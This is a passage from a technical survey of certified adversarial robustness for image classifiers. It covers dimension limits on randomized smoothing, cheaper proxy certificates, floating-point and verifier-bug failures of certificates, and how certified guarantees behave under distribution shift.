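*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) proves a similar limit even for noise that is not independent between pixels. A smoothing certificate has to hold for every possible original classifier, so the noise must have almost the same distribution before and after the attacker's shift. Otherwise, some classifier could tell the two apart. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise variance must therefore grow at least in proportion to n for 99% of the pixels. The paper concludes that Gaussian noise, with the radius divided by √n, is almost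 optimal.

For ℓ2 changes, Kumar and colleagues find no such dependence on n with Gaussian noise. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) nevertheless describes a dimension limit for ℓ2, based on a 2021 theorem by Wu and colleagues. For noise that is symmetric about the origin, the theorem limits the certified ℓ2 radius to 5/√n times the radius of a ball that contains roughly a share p of the noise. But with Gaussian noise of fixed σ, the ball's radius grows like σ√n, which cancels the √n in the denominator. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the limit stays near 2.5 however large the images are, well above the 0.64 that smoothing certifies. The limit shrinks only if the total length of the noise stays fixed as n grows.

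All these results concern the size of the certified radius. They don't increase the number of data points needed to estimate a refusal rate or of noisy copies needed to estimate p for one input. At a fixed ℓ∞ radius, a larger n leads to more refusals. The limits apply only to certificates that treat the original classifier as a black box. SortNet, whose certificates rely on the network's structure, reaches about 40% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

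### Cheaper certificates that are right on average

Zargarbashi and colleagues replace the smoothing certificate with the faster test mentioned earlier, which they call a proxy certificate. The proxy adds a single draw of noise to the input, runs the network once and approves the prediction if its score exceeds a threshold.

They choose the threshold on 200 to 500 held-out images without labels, and run the full smoothing certificate on each of these once. If the proxy approves an image that has no certificate, they count this as a possible error, because an attacker might be able to change the class of that image. With M calibration images, they use the lowest threshold for which

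(1 + number of possible errors) / (M + 1) ≤ corrected tolerance.

The correction is necessary because the calibration images are unaltered, while an attacker may alter the images that arrive in use. The mathematics used to certify a vote also gives a limit on how much a change of size r can raise the proxy's chance of approval. A tolerance of 5% therefore becomes Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and r = 0.14 this is 2.7%, so the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified images out of 500. For r = 0.75 the corrected tolerance is only 0.083%. Since the left side is always at least 1/(M + 1), this radius would require about 1,200 calibration images, and the basic method has no result at this radius.

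| Certifier on ImageNet, r ≈ 0.14 | Passes per image | Approved and correct | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz network (LipNeXt) | 1 | 41.2% | each input |
| Randomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 2,000 | 56.1% | each input, with high probability |
| Proxy certificate, ResNet-50 | 51 | 48.5% | an average over inputs |

The proxy needs 51 passes because it still chooses the class by a vote over 50 noisy copies. The number of passes overstates the Lipschitz network's advantage because that network has about 2 billion parameters, compared with about 25 million in ResNet-50.

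In a second version, the system runs the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This version takes 829 passes on average and approves 72.4% of the images, slightly more than the 70.1% that smoothing certifies. The extra images are ones the proxy approves without a valid certificate. The proxy also becomes less useful as the radius grows. At r = 0.5 it approves 29.0% of the images on its own, while smoothing certifies 54.7%.

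The guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over the choice of calibration images, the unaltered test inputs and the random noise. On average, at most 5% of inputs are both approved by the proxy and given a different class because of an attack. The rate can be higher for a particular class or calibration set, and it was 5.79% for a vision transformer at r = 0. The 5% is a share of all inputs, including rejected ones, so if the proxy approves 56% of inputs, up to 8.9% of its approvals could be false without violating the guarantee.

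This gives up the main advantage of certifying in use, a proof about the individual input. In ten dimensions, a single moved vertex has a probability of 0.05%, so the proxy could approve it every time and still stay far below the 5% limit. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest the method for tasks that tolerate a bounded error rate, such as auditing large datasets.

### Wrong predictions and inputs that were already altered

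Cullen and colleagues argue that current certificates "may provide more security theater than actual security". Their main objection is that a certificate can apply to a wrong prediction, whether the model made an ordinary mistake or someone altered the input before it arrived.

Ordinary mistakes are common even among certified predictions. In the ImageNet experiment by Zargarbashi and colleagues, smoothing certified 70.1% of the images at r = 0.14, but only 56.1% were both certified and correct, so one certified prediction in five was wrong. At r = 0.75, about one in ten was wrong, so a large radius is some evidence that a prediction is right, but not proof. An engineer can measure this error rate on fresh labelled data.

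The objection about altered inputs is only partly right, because if an input is certified at radius r, an attack of size r or less cannot have changed its class. Cullen and colleagues accept this. The disagreement is about whether real attackers stay within r.

Suppose a photograph of a stop sign is 0.10 from the network's decision boundary. Without certification, an attacker has to move it just over 0.10 to change the class. If the system abstains when the certified radius is below 0.141, the altered photograph must also end up at least 0.141 from any input of the original class, so the attacker has to move it at least 0.241. Requiring a certificate therefore adds the required radius to the distance that a successful attack must cover. An attacker who moves the photograph by 0.5, or rotates it, may still succeed. The wrong answer then comes with a valid certificate, so a certificate doesn't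 show that an input hasn't been attacked.

A certificate rules out attacks smaller than the certified size, and a missing certificate is ambiguous when the certifier is incomplete. Cullen and colleagues therefore go too far when they conclude that the absence of a certificate is the only reliable information a certification method currently provides.

They also warn that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who knows the certified radius at an input can skip the region inside it, which contains no adversarial examples, and search further away. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. A system can do this by returning its answer without the radius, although an attacker who has a copy of the network can compute the radius anyway. Even an attacker who knows the radius still needs a perturbation larger than it.

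### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

The proofs behind certificates use exact real numbers, but computers round them. Jin and colleagues developed an attack that exploits this rounding. It finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary, moves the input by the full certified radius in that direction, and then tries thousands of neighbouring floating-point values. If one of them changes the predicted class and lies within the certified radius of the original input, the certificate is false.

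For linear classifiers, an exact formula gives the radius, so the attack should never succeed. Against random linear classifiers in 100 dimensions, it succeeded about half the time when ordinary software calculated the perturbation's length, which rounding can make too small. It succeeded about 5% of the time when the researchers used a guaranteed upper limit on the length instead.

For neural networks, they first found a perturbation that changed the class, then ran a verifier to check a radius equal to the perturbation's length. A sound verifier should never certify that radius. But for an ordinarily trained MNIST network with 100 hidden units, a verifier based on a commercial optimisation program certified 1,531 of 9,671 such cases, or 15.8%. Another verifier wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 cases for a much smaller network. The attack also succeeded against randomized smoothing on up to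 21% of MNIST images, although smoothing allowed for only a 0.1% probability of error.

These rates measure how often certificates are false, not how large the errors are. For one MNIST image, the error was in the 13th decimal place of the radius, which makes almost no difference to an engineer who wants protection up to 0.141. But rounding errors can accumulate over many operations, and in an artificial example with very large input values, the radius was wrong by about 1,000. Jin and colleagues also note that one can construct a linear classifier for which an attack succeeds even after 0.1 is subtracted from the radius, so no fixed safety margin is sound for every network.

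Their remedy is rounded interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval guaranteed to contain the exact value. The certifier then reports the lower end of the radius's interval. With this change, the attack's success rate on random linear classifiers fell to zero. For a Lipschitz network, the change should add little computation when the network is in use, since computing the radius from the scores takes only a subtraction and a division.

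Programming errors are harder to anticipate. In the annual verification competition, the organisers usually don't know the right answer to a problem. If no verifier finds a valid counterexample, the organisers treat the network as robust, so a bug that makes a verifier miss a counterexample can go unnoticed. Troxell and colleagues therefore built 225 problems for which they could prove robustness without relying on a verifier. In one group, they computed the exact distance to the nearest input of another class and set the radius just below that distance.

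Several verifiers wrongly reported that some of these networks were not robust, mostly because of their numerical tolerances. In use, this error only causes an unnecessary refusal. One popular verifier made a more serious error when the team set the radius just above the exact distance, so that the right answer was "not robust". It reported that such networks were robust because of a bug in how it handled conditions joined by "or". Its developers have since fixed the bug.

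## What if future inputs come from a different distribution?

A failure rate estimated from samples applies only to future inputs from the same distribution. A small change in the distribution weakens the bound on that rate by a known amount, but measuring the change can take more data than certifying new samples. Certificates for individual inputs remain valid, and a system that certifies each input as it arrives keeps its guarantee, although it may refuse more inputs or make more mistakes.

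### Three ways the distribution can change

The inputs may change gradually, for example as a camera lens collects dirt. The system may move to a new setting, such as a hospital with different scanners. Or someone may choose the inputs on purpose.

If inputs change gradually, an engineer can keep certifying new samples. Suppose they certify 3,000 independent inputs, spread evenly over a month, and all pass. By the zero-failure rule, the average failure rate over the month is still at most 0.1% with 95% confidence, but the rate at the end of the month could be higher. A network that never fails for 29 days and then fails on 2% of inputs on the thirtieth day would pass this check 13% of the time.

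An engineer can collect 3,000 inputs from the new setting and certify them before anyone relies on the system there. This doesn't help against someone who chooses the inputs, because they can submit the same fragile input repeatedly.

### What a small shift does to the guarantee

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same input. At a distance of 0.001, the share of any kind of input changes by at most 0.1 percentage points.

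For a simple failure rate, we add this distance to the bound. If 3,000 clean samples give a bound of 0.1% and the distribution then shifts by 0.005, the new bound is 0.6%.

A guarantee about a small group of inputs suffers much more. An example is the limit of ε/p_min that Blohm and colleagues place on the share of fragile inputs among confident predictions, provided that at least a share p_min of all inputs is that confident. They prove that if the samples come from a distribution at total variation distance Λ from the future one, the limit becomes

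(ε + Λ)/(p_min − Λ).

The shift can raise the share of fragile inputs and lower the share of confident inputs, each by up to Λ. The table uses the paper's setting of ε = 0.0001.

| Shift Λ | Limit if 1% of inputs are confident enough | Limit if about half are |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.02% |
| 0.001 | 12% | 0.22% |
| 0.005 | 102%, so no guarantee | 1.0% |

If the distribution shifts by up to 0.0001 a day, the guarantee for the smallest group could become useless within 50 days.

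The formula is somewhat pessimistic, because a confident input that becomes fragile still belongs to the confident group. Accounting for this gives (ε + Λ)/p_min, which is 11% for a shift of 0.001 and 51% for a shift of 0.005, both far above the original 1%.

The shift in Blohm and colleagues' own experiments is too large for the theorem to be useful if we measure it between images. They sampled photographs with Gaussian noise and tested the guarantee on photographs without it. Pixel values in ordinary digital images are all multiples of 1/255, which is almost never true of noisy copies, so the total variation distance is practically 1. However, the proof requires only the distance between the distributions of two numbers per image, its robustness and the network's confidence. They prove that this distance is never larger than the one between the images. It may be far smaller, which would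 explain why most of their test results agreed with the guarantee.

### Why the size of a shift is hard to measure

Suppose the old distribution is uniform over all 2^n corners of an n-dimensional cube, and the new one is uniform over a randomly chosen half of them. Their total variation distance is 1/2. But draws from either look like a random collection of corners until some corner appears twice, which takes on the order of 2^(n/2) draws. That is about 33,000 for n = 30 and 10^118 for n = 784.

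The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the inputs must move to turn one distribution into the other. It is better suited than the total variation distance to small changes that affect every input. If all images become slightly brighter, the total variation distance can rise to 1 while the Wasserstein distance stays small.

Samples also give poor estimates of the Wasserstein distance in high dimensions. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025), a paper on fairness under shift, uses a bound on the distance between a sample and the distribution that produced it. When the number of dimensions n is large, this bound shrinks roughly in proportion to M^(−1/n), where M is the sample size. Halving it takes about 1,000 times as many samples for n = 10 and 10^236 times as many for n = 784. It takes fewer if the data lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

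Reducing each input to its robustness and confidence removes the dependence on n, but the measurement still needs a lot of data. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating the probability of just one region to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million new samples at 95% confidence. Blohm and colleagues' entire procedure takes about 990,000, so repeating it on the new distribution would take fewer.

### Guarantees that allow for a shift

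If every input moves by at most η, an engineer can compensate by certifying the old samples at radius r + η instead of r. An input that was robust at r + η is still robust at r after it moves, so the failure rate at r on the new distribution is no higher than the failure rate at r + η on the old one. For example, to guarantee a radius of 0.141 after a shift of up to 0.1, the engineer certifies at 0.241.

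*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses the same idea for thresholds on a numerical score. It adds the assumed maximum shift η to a threshold computed from calibration data. A separate term covers the error from using a finite sample.

A weaker assumption is that inputs move by at most ρ on average. At most a share ρ/t of them can then move by more than t, so we certify at r + t and add ρ/t to the failure rate. With ρ = 0.001 and t = 0.1, this adds one percentage point.

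These methods work only when the shift is small, but natural changes often alter pixel values a lot. Brightening every pixel of a 28 by 28 image by 5% of the brightness range moves the image a Euclidean distance of 0.05 × √784 = 1.4, about ten times the usual radius.

One solution is to measure distance by the strength of a known transformation. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, did this for changes in colour, brightness and saturation. Their system randomly transforms each input before classifying it. If the random transformations of two similar images overlap a lot, the network's average accuracy on those images can't differ much. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ in the transformation's parameters, an average shift of ρ lowers accuracy by at most

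2Φ(ρ/(2σ)) − 1,

which is 11 percentage points for σ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.141.

They also certified 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under colour shifts of any size. This version keeps one randomly chosen colour channel and rescales it, which cancels any change in that channel's overall strength. The guarantee does not cover fog or a new camera angle.

The same theorem covers attackers with a limited average budget. An attacker with an average budget of 0.1 can move one image in ten by 1.0 and leave the rest unchanged. The method needs only one noisy copy per input. It guarantees accuracy over the whole population, but not the stability of any single prediction, and it assumes that inputs keep their labels when the attacker moves them.

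Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, use the network's Lipschitz constant instead of random transformations. Their bound is

new average loss ≤ old average loss + ρ·L,

where L is a Lipschitz bound on the loss as a function of the input. Consider a 1-Lipschitz network and a loss that falls from 1 to 0 as the correct class's lead grows from 0 to 0.2. Then L is √2/0.2 ≈ 7.1. An average shift of 0.01 adds 0.07 to the loss, and a shift of 0.141 adds 1, which makes the bound useless.

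Gokavarapu and colleagues assume that ρ is known and that the probability of each label at a given input stays the same. The second assumption is too weak for their bound to hold. A network that always predicts class 0 has L = 0, so the bound implies that its error cannot increase. But its error does increase if the shift makes class-1 inputs more common. The proof does not account for neighbouring inputs that have different labels. The bound does hold under Kumar and colleagues' assumption that each input keeps its label as it moves.

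If the same inputs are labeled differently in the new data, certified accuracy can fall, but the failure rate stays the same because it depends only on the network's predictions. *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) separates the effect of such label changes from the effect of input changes. Its method, which predicts sets of labels, gives more weight to old samples that resemble the new data. It also trains the network's internal representation to reduce the remaining distance between the old and new data.

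Distributionally robust training prepares the network for a shift by minimising the loss on the worst distribution within a chosen distance of the training data. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) proves an upper bound on the loss that covers both sampling error and attacks of a stated size. The probability that the loss exceeds this bound falls exponentially as the sample size grows. But the guarantee depends on choosing a large enough distance before seeing the new data.

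*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) instead presents an algorithm that tests whether the new inputs' moments (averages of powers and products of the input numbers) are close to the expected ones. Matching moments limit how many inputs can be extreme. For example, if the average fourth power of some quantity is 3, as in a standard normal distribution, at most 3/5⁴ ≈ 0.5% of its values can lie more than 5 from zero. The guarantee covers ordinary prediction error on the tested inputs, not robustness.

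### How certificates changed on shifted images

In *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions*, Sun, Mehra and colleagues (2021) applied randomized smoothing to CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of corruption. The average certified radius fell, in some cases by more than half, under changes that affect large areas of the image, such as fog, frost and lower contrast. It fell much less under fine-grained changes such as pixel noise, which resemble the noise used in training.

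*Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) trained networks on three of four image styles (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches) and tested them on the fourth. The average certified radius of correctly classified images fell by only about 6%. For tissue images from an unseen hospital, certified accuracy fell about four times as much as it did between styles.

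Visual similarity did not predict how much certified robustness fell on a new style. Photographs were the least similar to the other styles by a standard measure, yet networks trained without photographs had larger certified radii on them than on the styles used in training.

The team also attacked adversarially trained networks with ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255. The results show how differently accuracy and robustness can respond to a shift, although they are not certificates.

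| Images | Ordinary accuracy, familiar → new source | Accuracy under attack, familiar → new source |
|---|---|---|
| Four image styles | 92.8% → 75.3% | 76.0% → 56.7% |
| Wildlife photographs from new locations | 71.6% → 27.5% | 52.9% → 4.0% |
| Tissue images from a new hospital | 95.3% → 91.4% | 83.3% → 61.0% |

At the new hospital, ordinary accuracy fell by 4 points and accuracy under attack fell by 22, so an engineer who monitored only ordinary accuracy would have missed the larger drop.

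The average certified radius can also fall simply because the network makes more mistakes. In *Certified Causal Defense with Generalizable Robustness*, Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2024) coloured handwritten digits so that colour strongly indicated the class in training but indicated the wrong class in testing. The average certified radius was 0.07, compared with 0.37 on ordinary digits. But misclassified images count as zero, and accuracy was 21%, compared with 72%. Among correctly classified images, the average radius was therefore about 0.33 for coloured digits and 0.51 for ordinary ones, a much smaller difference. The network may have been quite stable while relying on colour. Qiao and colleagues propose training on features that determine the class in every setting, such as a digit's shape. Their guarantee assumes that the relationship between these features and the class never changes.

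In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) tested whether networks with high certified accuracy are also more accurate on images with ordinary corruption. They trained networks with six certified training methods and measured accuracy on digits with 15 kinds of corruption absent from training. Certified training greatly improved accuracy under some corruptions and severely reduced it under others, notably changes in brightness. The ranking by certified accuracy did not correlate strongly with the ranking by accuracy on corrupted images.

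This is weak evidence that certified accuracy has no predictive value, because the six methods had almost the same certified accuracy. It ranged from 98.21% to 98.52% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, and from 93.64% to 93.95% at 0.3. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each figure is about 0.1 percentage points at the smaller radius and 0.2 at the larger, so much of the ranking could be due to chance. The uneven effect across corruptions is more informative, because it shows that a model with high certified accuracy on clean digits can still fail under some changes that leave the digits readable.

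### Certificates on unfamiliar inputs

A network can be very stable on inputs that resemble nothing in its training data. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, prove that this is typical of ReLU networks far from the data. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear in each. Almost every straight path outward from the origin eventually enters a region that extends forever. The gap between the top score and the others then keeps growing along the path, so a certificate will hold for any ball that fits inside the region. Pixel values have a limited range, so this theorem does not directly describe real images.

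The team therefore compared certified radii on familiar and unfamiliar images. If the radius contained no information about which images were familiar, a familiar image would have a larger radius than an unfamiliar one 50% of the time. The figure was 78% to 94% for networks trained on handwritten digits and tested on letters, Japanese characters and clothing. For most networks trained on traffic signs, it was 55% to 72% when the unfamiliar images were house numbers or photographs of animals and other objects. For one of these networks, trained with PGD attacks, at a radius small enough for 95% of the traffic signs to be certified, at least 90% of the unfamiliar images were certified too.

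One traffic-sign network had larger radii on the unfamiliar images than on traffic signs. When a traffic sign was compared with an unfamiliar image, the probability that the sign had the larger radius was only 19% to 34%. The network's training had included unrelated photographs so that it would have low confidence on unfamiliar inputs. A low-confidence prediction can still be stable, because the top class can keep a small lead over a long distance if the scores barely change.

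Certificates also became worse at separating right from wrong predictions when the team altered the traffic signs themselves. For an adversarially trained network, a correctly classified sign had a larger certified radius than a misclassified one 88% of the time. This fell to 77% when the team rotated the signs by up to 30 degrees, and to 54% when it shrank them to as little as a tenth of their size.

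A system that abstains only when it has no certificate would therefore accept many unfamiliar inputs. Franco and colleagues recommend adding a separate detector for them. Four standard detectors scored at least 97% on the same scale with the network trained on unrelated photographs, but only 54% to 89% with the network trained on PGD attacks, so a detector has to be tested with the network it will protect.
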